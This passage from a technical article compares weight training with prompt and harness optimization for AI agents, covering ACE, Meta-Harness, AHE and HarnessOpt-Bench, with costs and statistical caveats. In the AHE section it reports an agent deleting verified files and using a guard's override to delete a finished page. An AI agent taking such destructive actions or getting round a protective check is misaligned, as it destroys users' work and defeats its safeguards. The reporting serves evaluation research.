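Feedback that good is not always available. On a task of labeling financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers. When it updated its playbook during the test without them, accuracy fell to 67.3%, apparently because wrong lessons had entered the playbook and stayed there.

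Playbooks also get long. In tests by Lu and colleagues, ACE's playbooks averaged about 36,000 tokens and GEPA's prompts averaged 2,000, but the two methods had similar scores. Each task in those tests asked for one short program, so accumulated advice probably helps less there than on AppWorld. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the cost of the extra length. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that this *caching* cut the bill for input tokens by 82.6%.

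*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of attempts, as GRPO does, but doesn't change the model's weights. The model attempts each problem five times. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it summarizes them, explains the difference and writes a short lesson. It then adds, changes or deletes entries in a list that goes into every later prompt. On AIME 2025, learning from one attempt at a time gave only about a quarter of the gain that comparing attempts did.

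The learning run made three passes over 100 mathematics problems, with 1,500 rollouts in total. It took six hours and cost about $18. Cai and colleagues compare this with about $10,000 for ReTool, a reinforcement learning method that teaches a model to solve problems by writing and running code. AFM, another trained agent, cost about as much as ReTool. The table shows percentage scores before and after learning, with a code tool available throughout.

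| Model | Method | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight training (ReTool) | $10,000 | 29.6 to 67.0 | 23.1 to 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight training (AFM) | $10,000 | 29.6 to 66.7 | 23.1 to 59.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Written lessons | $4 | 29.1 to 33.5 | 19.5 to 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Written lessons | $3 | 13.5 to 14.9 | 9.6 to 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Written lessons | $18 | 80.0 to 82.7 | 67.9 to 73.3 |

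The cheapest way to get a high score in this table is to use a better model. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus outscored every trained model even without written lessons. Among models of similar size, weight training added 26 to 37 points, while written lessons added 4 to 6. Written lessons are therefore fairly priced at $18 for a modest improvement to a strong model, but they don't match the improvement from $10,000 of weight training.

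### Tasks and rollouts in documented runs

The next table counts the distinct tasks whose results guided each run, including validation tasks, separately from the rollouts.

| Run | Distinct tasks | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| RHO (Pan and colleagues) | 10, chosen from a larger pool | 103 |
| ACE on AppWorld | AppWorld's training tasks | 357 |
| Training-Free GRPO, mathematics | 100 | 1,500 |
| Automatic harness editing (Lin and colleagues) | 89 | At least 1,780 |
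| GEPA, six tasks | 90 to 450 | 1,839 to 7,051 |
| Meta-Harness, rerun by Lu and colleagues | 300 to 350 | Limits of 3,600 to 5,400 |
| HERO's prompt optimizer | 500 to 2,150 | Limits of 3,600 to 5,400 |
| GRPO in the GEPA comparison | 90 to 450 | 24,000 |
| ReTool and similar trained agents | Typically thousands | About 20,000 GPU-hours for ReTool |

The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from two attempts at each of 89 tasks over ten rounds. Prompt optimization often uses even fewer tasks. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with 25 training and 25 validation examples.

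GEPA used fewer rollouts than GRPO but the same tasks. On AIME, GRPO trained on 45 problems, attempting each about 530 times on average, and still had the best score of any method. Weight training can therefore work with few distinct tasks, at least in mathematics, though developers of trained agents usually collect thousands. A wide range of tasks reduces the risk that the model memorizes answers instead of learning skills.

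Harness search can also have too few tasks to work with. Lu and colleagues reran Meta-Harness with GPT-5. In Meta-Harness, an AI can rewrite control code as well as prompts. They gave the AI 50 or 100 tasks to diagnose and used 250 more to choose which harness to keep. The table shows the average success rate on held-out tasks over three runs.

| Benchmark | Start | After Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
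| BIRD-SQL | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| BigCodeBench (Python) | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| DSCodeBench (data science) | 44.7% | 46.0% |
| CypherBench (graph databases) | 74.0% | 77.0% |

The average gain was 0.1 points. The search kept the starting harness unless a new one scored better on the 250 tasks, so the two declines suggest that it chose harnesses that had scored well by chance. The standard error of one score on 250 tasks is about three points, and each search compared roughly a dozen to thirty candidates, so the best candidate's score can easily be several points too high. Each task also requires only one program, which leaves less room for control code to help than in a long agent task.

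### When training the weights is the better choice

Training makes most sense when the model lacks a skill that instructions can't supply. The clearest evidence comes from the 32-billion-parameter models in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, where training produced gains several times larger than lessons did. Weak models may also be unable to use written lessons. On a sample of 51 web search tasks, lessons lowered QwQ-32B's score from 27.5% to 25.5%, a difference of only one task.

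A team can test for a missing skill by giving the agent explicit instructions and having it try a failing task 20 or 50 times. If the agent never fails with those instructions, the team needs a better prompt. If it succeeds occasionally, it has some of the skill, and reinforcement learning can make the successes more frequent. If it never succeeds, the reinforcement learning method GRPO has no successes to learn from, so the team needs a stronger model, easier practice tasks, or worked solutions for the model to imitate.

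Heavy use is another reason to train, because a small trained model can be cheaper to run. Cai and colleagues estimate that ReTool's model costs about $0.005 per problem on a server with four rented GPUs, while DeepSeek's much larger model costs about $0.02 through its paid service. But the server costs $2 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, so the paid service is cheaper below 100 problems an hour, a quarter of the server's capacity.

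Training also makes more sense when the work stays much the same. If the shop changes its refund policy, an employee can edit the prompt in minutes, but a model that learned the old policy from thousands of rollouts may need another training run. Facts that frequently change belong in the context or a database, even if the team trains the model.

Reinforcement learning also needs a verifier that the team can trust over thousands of attempts. If the verifier sometimes accepts a response that falsely promises a refund, training makes such promises more likely. Harness search uses the same faulty scores, but it produces text that a person can read and correct.

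Training a model for one kind of work can make it worse at another. ReTool's training in mathematics more than doubled its base model's AIME scores but lowered the model's score on a web search benchmark from 31.9% to 18.3%. The shop could give the same model one list of written lessons for refunds and another for website repairs, but if it used training instead, it might need two models or a mix of training tasks that covers both.

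Many teams cannot train the model they use, because the companies that make the strongest models often do not let customers train them. These teams can either change the harness and environment or switch to a model with downloadable weights and accept its limits.

### Changing the harness and weights together

A team that can train the model can improve both its weights and the harness. *Co-Harness* (2026) alternates between improving the harness while the model stays fixed and training the model on the cleaner attempts that the new harness produces. It describes a direct search for the best combination of weights and harness as impractical because each harness test requires full rollouts, rewards are sparse, and a weight change can alter which harness edits make sense.

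*HarnessX* (2026) has one of the clearer comparisons between editing the harness alone and also training the model. The combined method stores the agent's scored attempts each round and uses them both to edit the harness and to train the model with GRPO. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, harness changes alone peaked at 37.4% and the combined method at 41.7%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the peaks were 49.0% and 54.0%. These gains are modest, and a lucky round can inflate a peak score. The combined method also had extra computation for training.

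A good prompt can help training get started. It may let the agent solve some tasks it would otherwise always fail, which gives GRPO successes to compare with failures. For instance, if the shop's agent never checks identity unprompted, the team could add an instruction to do so during training, then test whether the agent still checks without it.

Results also depend on which attempts the team trains on. *CoTrace* (2026) kept the search and training methods fixed and varied how it selected recorded attempts. With the alternative selections, weight training helped in one case but not the other. A passing attempt can still be a bad example, perhaps because the agent repeated the same step many times before succeeding, or because the verifier was wrong.

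*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) warns that when both the harness and the model change, what the harness requires can stop matching what the model has learned. For example, a model trained to call the shop's refund tool might keep using the old input names after a harness edit changes them. *VACE* (2026) reduces this risk by accepting a harness edit only if it passes a validation test with the model's current weights.

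It makes sense for most teams to fix the harness first. Harness changes are usually much cheaper to try than a training run. A working harness also helps the agent succeed more often, which gives the team more successful attempts to use as training data if it later trains the model.

### What two teams would pay

Suppose one shop has 60 scored refund tasks and handles 200 conversations a day, while another has 20,000 scored tasks and handles 8,000 conversations a day. For simplicity, assume that a conversation costs $0.02 through a paid service, the same as one of Cai and colleagues' mathematics problems, and that a server has the same price and capacity as theirs. These are 2025 prices, and real conversations could cost much more or less.

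The small shop could use 15 tasks for training, 25 for validation and 20 as a held-out set. If GEPA tries 30 rewrites and accepts ten, it needs 455 rollouts: 25 for the starting prompt, 180 for the tests on three tasks, and 250 to validate the accepted rewrites. Running the old and new prompts five times each on the held-out tasks adds 200. The 655 rollouts cost about $13, plus a little for the model calls that write the new prompts.

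People's time costs far more. If each task takes half an hour to write and check, the 60 tasks take 30 hours. Measurement is the main constraint, because with 20 held-out tasks and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is about ten percentage points. The shop could confirm that a broken refund process now works, but it couldn't detect a slight improvement in a good one. It should add more tasks next, since neither GEPA nor reinforcement learning can solve this problem. Training would also commit the shop to a server at $48 a day, when its conversations cost $4 a day through the paid service.

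The large shop can set aside 1,000 held-out tasks, which cuts the standard error to about 1.3 points at a success rate of 80%. It could spend $100 on 5,000 rollouts of harness search before deciding whether to train. If it then pays $10,000 to train a smaller model, how soon it recovers that money depends on how many conversations it handles.

| Conversations a day | Paid service, per day | Own server, per day | Time to recover $10,000 |
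|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $4 | $48 | Never |
| 2,400 | $48 | $48 | Never |
| 4,800 | $96 | $48 | 208 days |
| 8,000 | $160 | $48 | 89 days |

At 8,000 conversations a day, training would pay for itself in about three months if the small model worked as well as the large one. That condition is demanding because the shop would save only $112 a day, and two more mistaken $80 refunds a day would cost more than that. The shop would also need spare capacity for busy hours, and it might have to train again when its policies change or a better base model comes out.

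The shop can test the condition before it pays for training. It could tune the prompts separately for the small and large models, then run both models on the 1,000 held-out tasks for about $40 or less. If the small model is nearly as good, the shop can switch to it without training. If it is well behind but succeeds at least sometimes on most tasks, training has a realistic chance of closing the gap.

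## How does an AI rewrite a whole harness automatically?

GEPA rewrites prompts and ACE adds entries to a playbook, but neither can move the identity check into the refund tool, because that requires changing code. Several systems published in 2026 give a coding agent a harness's files and let it edit code as well as text. The agent that suggests the edits is the *proposer*, and the fixed model that attempts the tasks is the *executor*. All these systems run a loop much like LangChain's. The executor attempts the tasks in the search set, the proposer diagnoses the failures and edits the harness, and the executor attempts the tasks again to test whether the edit is worth keeping.

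The edits can be varied. *BOXBOX* (2026), which applies such a loop to long-running performance optimization, lists several. One is a rule to alternate between the old and new versions when measuring a gain that is close to noise. Another makes a tool wait longer for a command, so that the model uses fewer turns checking whether it has finished. A third makes a call to recover the session instead of crashing.

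Automatic agent design is older than these systems. In 2024, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) had a model write new agents as code, building on its earlier discoveries. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine had agents repeatedly modify their own code. Lee and colleagues, whose Meta-Harness leaves the whole diagnosis to a coding agent, think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

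### Meta-Harness keeps every earlier attempt

Meta-Harness, published in March 2026, keeps a folder of source code, scores and full traces for each harness it has tested. The search begins with a few existing harnesses. In each round the proposer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, searches the folders with ordinary text commands and usually writes two or three new harnesses. The program discards any that fail a quick test, scores the rest on the search set and adds a folder for each.

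The proposer is free to choose which earlier harness to build on, and whether to make a small edit or start again. When accuracy and context length both matter, the search returns every harness that no other harness beats on both, and the team chooses among them.

A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of evidence, while the earlier methods that Lee and colleagues reviewed, including GEPA, used at most about 30,000 tokens per step. The proposer can't read that much evidence at once, so it has to choose which files to open. In the coding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round. About 40% were traces, and a similar share were source code.

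The proposer also follows a short set of instructions written by people. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions affected the search more than changing the number of rounds did. They recommend that the instructions state what the proposer must produce and what it may not touch, but leave the diagnosis to the proposer.

### Do summaries work as well as traces?

Lee and colleagues tested which evidence mattered by running the search on text classification with three levels of access. At every level, the proposer could read the code of earlier harnesses. The table shows accuracy on the search set.

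| What the proposer could also read | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median harness from the search with traces beat the best harness from either of the other searches. Adding summaries to the scores barely helped. A likely reason is that a summary written before the next edit leaves out details that matter only after that edit fails.

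The result covers one kind of task and does not come from held-out data, but a gap of 15 points between medians is hard to explain by luck. The result also seems to conflict with tests of RHO, where raw traces without a diagnosis brought almost no gain. But RHO edits the harness in a single round, while the proposer in Meta-Harness can reread old traces after seeing the effects of its edits.

### What Meta-Harness found

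The table compares the harness that Meta-Harness produced with the strongest alternative in each experiment.

| Task | Scored on | Strongest alternative | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Separate test sets | 40.9% (ACE) | 48.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 200 new problems, average of five models | 38.1% (examples retrieved by meaning) | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | The same 89 tasks as the search | 81.8% (ForgeCode) | 76.4% |
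| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | The same 89 tasks as the search | 35.5% (Goose) | 37.6% |

Classification gives the strongest result. The executor, GPT-OSS-120B, sees labeled examples one at a time and then labels new cases. It predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting materials of a chemical reaction from its product. The winning harness lists every possible label, adds the most relevant past example of each, and shows pairs of similar examples with different labels. It uses less than a quarter as much context as ACE.

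Most of the gain came from the criminal charges task, where the new harness was 45% accurate, compared with 29% for ACE. On the chemistry task, it scored two points lower than ACE. On nine other datasets that the search had never used, it averaged 73.1% and ACE averaged 70.2%, so the design was not specific to the original three.

For mathematics, the harness could retrieve examples from more than 500,000 solved problems. The search produced a program that uses keywords to sort each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and uses a different retrieval rule for each. On average, accuracy was 4.7 points higher than with no examples. But ordinary keyword search gained 3.4 points, so the program added only 1.3 more, which could easily be noise on 200 problems. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, although they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to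 select the harness. The other four gained about five points on average, so the benefit of retrieval carried over to new models.

The coding scores are the weakest evidence, because the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues argue that this is standard practice on Terminal-Bench and that splitting such a small benchmark would weaken the search. They also checked the harness for task-specific text. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness beat Terminus-KIRA, the stronger of its two starting harnesses, by 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks. ForgeCode scored higher, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code.

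### Six failed edits and one that worked

In one ten-round coding search, the starting harness scored 64.4%. In each of the first two rounds, the proposer combined a repair to the control code with new instructions telling the agent to clean up after itself. The scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%.

In the third round, the proposer noted that both failures shared the cleanup instructions. It guessed that agents were deleting files they still needed, so it removed those instructions and kept only the repairs. The score recovered to 63.3%. Three more edits to the prompt and control flow also lowered the score.

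The proposer then left the existing parts alone and added a command that runs before the agent starts. The command lists the files, programming languages, package managers and memory available on the machine, and the harness puts this list in the first prompt. This seventh harness was the best so far, and it did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks, most of which needed specialized software such as chess engines or biology libraries. LangChain's engineers had made a very similar change by hand on the same benchmark.

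The diagnosis was sensible, but the scores alone would not justify it. They are consistent with about 90 attempts per harness, and with that many attempts a drop of 5.6 points is less than one standard error. The traces are better evidence because they can show an agent deleting a file that the task required.

### AHE makes a prediction with every edit

In AHE, the system presented in *Agentic Harness Engineering* in April 2026, the proposer must predict the effects of each edit before testing it. It records the evidence, the suspected cause, the change, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. For the shop, the proposer might cite 18 conversations in which the agent skipped the identity check, and propose moving the check into the refund tool. It would list those 18 conversations as expected fixes and refunds to customers without an account as a risk.

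The starting harness has a single tool, which runs shell commands. In each round, the executor attempts all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks twice. The program compares the results with the last round's predictions and undoes edits that did not work. A second agent then reads the traces and writes a report on each task, plus an overview. The proposer makes its next edits after this and can open the traces to verify a claim in the reports. All three agents use GPT-5.4, and ten rounds took about 32 hours.

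One series of edits addressed the same problem that Meta-Harness had faced. On a task that requires a rendered image, the agent made the right image, checked it, deleted it during cleanup and then submitted. The prompt already advised against destroying verified work. The proposer strengthened the prompt's rules and added a guard to the shell tool. The guard records the files involved in a successful check and blocks commands that would delete them. The agent failed both attempts at the task before these edits and passed both afterward.

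The guard had an override for cases where deletion was legitimate. On another task, which asked for a working web server, the agent used the override to delete the finished page. The proposer then removed the override for such files, and that task also went from zero passes to two. Two attempts is a small sample, but in both cases the trace shows that the guard blocked the command and the file survived as a result.

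Over the whole run, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9% with the same model. Starting from the same simple harness, ACE reached 68.9% and Training-Free GRPO 72.3%.

The gain is 13 more passes in 178 attempts, or about 1.6 standard errors if the attempts are independent. It probably overstates the real improvement somewhat, because 77.0% is the best score from ten rounds on the same tasks that guided the edits. Some of the gain may also come from outside knowledge, because during the first round another agent searched the web for techniques that top teams use on Terminal-Bench and wrote them up for the proposer.

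### Does the AHE harness work elsewhere?

*Agentic Harness Engineering* also tests the finished harness, without further edits, on other models and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Starting harness | AHE harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.5% | 41.6% |
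| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% |

GPT-5.4 also gained 2.3 points on Terminal-Bench at two other reasoning levels. None of these gains is large compared with its noise, but if the harness made no difference, all five Terminal-Bench results would rise by luck only about 1 time in 32. So the harness probably helps other models. But these models attempted the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits, so the gains are little evidence of how the harness would do on new tasks.

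On SWE-bench Verified, which tests new tasks, the harness solved only two more out of 500, but it used 12% fewer tokens.

### Which parts of the harness helped?

The next experiment put one part of the finished AHE harness at a time into the starting harness. The memory held 12 lessons about unusual cases. The shell tool had grown to 1,364 lines of code, the middleware made the agent do a final check before finishing, and the system prompt contained 79 lines of general rules.

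| Harness | All 89 tasks | The 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| Full AHE harness | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. *Agentic Harness Engineering* attributes the shortfall to overlap. The memory, the middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to check its work before finishing, so with all three it repeats checks and runs short of turns on long tasks. The average score also gave the proposer little incentive to protect performance on hard tasks, because 55 of the 89 tasks are of medium difficulty.

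This kind of overlap is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The sum of 11.1 points leaves out the system prompt, which lowered the score by 2.3 points. Including it brings the sum to 8.8, and the remaining gap of 1.5 points is about one task. The evidence is also weak on the hard tasks, where memory helped and the other three parts hurt, so the four effects add up to almost zero.

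The scores for single parts also appear to come from one attempt per task, so the two-task drop from the system prompt may be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the gain did not depend on the prompt. That fits the case of the deleted image, where the agent lost the image despite written advice but kept it once the tool blocked the command that deleted it.

### Why are regressions harder to predict?

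AHE's proposer names the tasks that each edit should fix or might break, so its predictions can be scored. *Precision* is the share of its predictions that came true, and *recall* is the share of actual changes that it predicted.

| | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 33.7% | 11.8% |
| Precision of random guesses | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| Recall | 51.4% | 11.1% |
| Recall of random guesses | 10.6% | 5.4% |

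The proposer predicted about half of the fixes but only one in nine regressions. It writes each edit after reading about failures, so it has details of what went wrong in the tasks it is trying to fix, but much less reason to study tasks that passed. In the shop's case, the proposer would have read about the 18 skipped identity checks, but probably not about the refunds that went through for customers without an account.

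The comparison with random guesses makes the proposer look somewhat better than it is, because those guesses seem to cover all 89 tasks, including ones that always pass and so can't be fixed. By a rough calculation, random guesses would correctly predict a fix about 20% of the time if limited to tasks with room to improve, and a regression about 8% of the time if limited to passing tasks. On that basis, the proposer's precision is less than twice as good as chance for both fixes and regressions. A team can use the list of risks as a starting point for review, but it still has to rerun the tasks that nobody expected to break.

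### Self-Harness: the executor edits its own harness

Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.6 as its proposer even when the executor was a much weaker model. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can improve its own harness. Each of its three executors, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5, proposed edits to its own harness, starting from a short prompt and basic file and shell tools.

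The system first groups failures together only if they match on what the verifier rejected, what the agent did, and how that behavior contributed to the rejection. For example, a file might be missing in one rollout because the agent kept exploring endlessly, and in another because the agent accidentally deleted it. These failures need different repairs. The system then gives the model the groups, some successful behavior to preserve, and a summary of earlier edits. The model proposes several distinct edits, each as small as possible and aimed at one cause.

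Every edit must pass a regression test on two sets of tasks. The model sees evidence from the first set but never from the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

$$\Delta_1 \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_2 \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) > 0$$

In words, neither score may fall and at least one must rise. If several edits pass, the system merges them.

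The second set's scores help decide which edits are kept, so it is not strictly held-out, although Zhang and colleagues call it that. The rule is also fairly lenient. By chance, an edit with no effect would leave each score the same or higher a little over half the time, and would pass on both sets roughly 30% of the time. With several proposals in each round, some useless edits will be accepted, and the final scores on the second set are probably a little too high.

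The table gives those scores, with two attempts at each task. The count of 21 for Terminal-Bench is inferred from the percentages. The standard errors treat all attempts as independent.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks in second set | Before | After | Gain, in points | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniMax M2.5 | 21 | 40.5% | 61.9% | 21.4 | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 14.3 | 10.0 |
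| Terminal-Bench 2, GLM-5 | 21 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5 | 33 | 34.8% | 40.9% | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 33 | 18.2% | 39.4% | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 | 33 | 48.5% | 50.0% | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax M2.5 | 90 | 45.6% | 55.0% | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 24.4 | 4.8 |
| AppWorld, GLM-5 | 90 | 41.1% | 77.8% | 36.7 | 4.8 |

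All nine scores rose, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the acceptance rule makes a fall unlikely. The three gains of more than 2.5 standard errors, two on AppWorld and one on SWE-bench, are convincing, but GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench is only one extra pass in 66 attempts.

The edits were mostly a few lines long. On Terminal-Bench, MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create a first version of the required file early, and a warning after 50 tool messages that it might be stuck in a loop. GLM-5's large gain on AppWorld came from a rule to read every page of results before changing anything, because the agent had been acting on the first page alone, and a rule to return no text when a task asks only for an action. The first rule would help almost any office assistant, while the second may mostly reflect how AppWorld expects an agent to finish.

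These results show that a mid-sized model can repair a very simple harness for itself, but only a comparison of several proposers on the same harness could show whether a stronger one would do better.

### Which models make good proposers?

*HarnessOpt-Bench* makes that comparison. It gives each proposer the same starting harness, executor and limits on testing, and lets it decide what to test and when to stop. The proposer can read traces from a development set but sees only its average score on a validation set. The benchmark then scores the proposer's final choice of harness on hidden test tasks.

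Because the tasks start from different scores, the benchmark reports the share of the possible improvement that the proposer achieved:

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{1 - s_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 40% to 70% gives *g* = 0.5, since it covers half the distance to 100%. The main experiment tested five models in three coding harnesses on four tasks, with three runs per combination, for 180 runs. The table shows the average *g* for each model in one coding harness, mini-swe-agent.

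| Proposer | Office documents | Web research | Terminal-Bench | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Claude Opus 5 was clearly the best proposer overall and GPT-5.6 Terra clearly the worst, but the data showed no clear order among the other three. The clear differences remained when other models ran the finished harnesses, though the harnesses lost part of their gain on three of the four tasks. Across five releases each of Claude Opus and GPT, from November 2025 to July 2026, the gains from their harnesses rose with most new releases, so later models may well do better. Running a model in its own company's coding harness gave no consistent advantage.

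The starting harness mattered at least as much as the proposer. *HarnessOpt-Bench* repeated two of the tasks with starting harnesses of different quality. The last column shows the paper's average results, converted to percentage points.

| Task | Starting score | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0% | 31 |
| General assistant | 47.5% | 8.6 |
| General assistant | 59.6% | 0.9 |
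| Terminal-Bench | 0% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1% | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | 38.0% | 1.2 |

The searches that started from the best harnesses gained about one point on average. Searching also didn't always beat using a ready-made harness. On the general assistant task, the best proposer's harness averaged 45%, while the ready-made OpenHands scored 50.8% without any tuning. On Terminal-Bench, the best search result was about 45%, compared with 60.7% for OpenCode, another ready-made harness. On the other two tasks, the best searches beat every ready-made harness by about five points. A team with a crude harness should probably try a few ready-made ones before paying for a search.

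Some of the gains also come from extra computation. In one run on office documents, Claude Opus 5 had the executor answer each question three times and combine the answers, then raised this to five and later tried six. The extra computation can be worthwhile, but every question requires it for as long as the harness is in use.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, proposers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation results tended to achieve less, which seems to contradict Meta-Harness on the value of traces. But this is only a correlation, and proposers may read more because they are struggling. Only 7 of the 180 runs asked for full traces, and the short summary that proposers had of each test case may have been enough for these tasks. Lee and colleagues controlled what the proposer could read, so their experiment is better evidence that traces help, at least in classification. The *HarnessOpt-Bench*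 runs that edited more kinds of component gained more, although that could simply reflect more effort.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, had nine models improve a simple harness. The best raised the score on 448 unseen tasks by 16.6 points to 46.3, just short of the 47.5 scored by a human-made harness. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) classed 44.8% to 48.2% of the edits in real searches as harmful, and found that proposers were little better than chance at predicting whether their own edits would help. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, found almost no difference between seven proposers, even though one had only 9 billion parameters. Their average gains were within 3.1 points of each other on every benchmark.

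That last result probably differs from the others because the proposers could edit only skills, prompts and memories. Writing down a missing step after reading a failed trace is fairly easy, and in one case the small model and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly the same procedure. Rewriting control code and deciding which experiments to run are harder, which gave the stronger models in *HarnessOpt-Bench* more room to do better. The shop could reasonably use a cheap model to write lessons about refunds and a strong one when the search is allowed to change the refund tool.

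## How much of the measured gain is real improvement?

Suppose the shop runs such a search, and the share of correct refunds on the search set rises from 60% to 75%. Apart from luck, three things could explain the rise.

The new harness may simply be better. If the search moved the identity check into the refund tool, new customers will benefit as much as the ones in the test cases.

The new harness may also use more computation on each task. A harness that works through every complaint three times and acts on the majority answer will probably make fewer mistakes, but it uses about three times as much computation per conversation. The shop might have achieved a similar gain without the search by running its old harness three times. Using more computation per task without changing the model is called *test-time scaling*.

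The measured gain may also come from fitting the harness to peculiarities of the search set. If every complaint in the shop's tests is genuine, a harness that approves all refunds gets a perfect score, but in real use it would also refund false complaints. Held-out cases from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because those complaints are genuine too.

### The same budget without a search

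Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that studies of harness search had not properly ruled out the last two explanations. They tested four methods, each with a budget of five attempts per task, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of Terminal-Bench 2 that repairs 28 of its 89 tasks.

- *Parallel attempts* are five independent tries with the starting harness.
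- *Sequential attempts* also use the starting harness, but each try begins with a summary of the one before.
- *Harness search* uses AHE to produce a series of harnesses for all the tasks, with one attempt at each task under each harness.
- *Per-task harness search* rewrites the harness separately for each task after every attempt.

The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. None of the methods had access to the benchmark's tests in the first column, but all of them did in the other two.

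| Method | pass@1, no tests | pass@1, with tests | pass@5, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
| Parallel attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential attempts | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness search | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Per-task harness search | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

With tests available, harness search raised pass@1 by only 2.1 points, to 69.7%, while five parallel attempts raised the reported pass@1 by 14.4 points, to 82.0%. The 82.0% is really a pass@5, because the tests selected a passing attempt whenever at least one of the five passed. The 69.7% is the average success rate of one attempt under the best harness, with no test to choose the result.

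Parallel attempts' lead over harness search shrinks to three points on pass@5, and most of that lead comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness search scored 89.3%, slightly above the 87.1% for parallel attempts.

A programmer who has already written tests for a new feature can run an agent five times and keep whichever version passes. The shop can't do this with a live complaint, because it would need to know the correct refund in advance to write a test. The column without tests is closer to the shop's situation. It shows a gain of 4.1 points when the model judged its own five attempts and chose one.

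That gain requires five attempts at every future task, whereas a team runs a harness search once and can then make one attempt per task. A small gain from a search could therefore be better value if it carries over to new tasks.

To test this, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 held-out tasks. Average success on the held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the search to ten rounds did not help Claude Opus 4.6.

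This result rules out a large gain but not a small one, because the standard error of the difference is about five points with two runs of three models on 34 tasks. The search had also produced little gain on the tasks it used, so there was little improvement to transfer to other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also read the edits. Many were sensible, such as telling the agent to produce the required file early or to copy fragile data before changing it. But the same group of hard tasks kept failing. The per-task searches mostly recorded fixes specific to one task, such as which version of the program Coq to install before building a particular compiler. A competent agent can often work out such details in one attempt, so recording them saves time but rarely makes a failing task succeed.

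### Why did the search work in games?

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results on Terminal-Bench. Agents already solve most of the tasks, and the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning. Scores may also depend little on the harness, since a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks a model can solve at all. They therefore tried hard, unfamiliar games that give detailed feedback during play.

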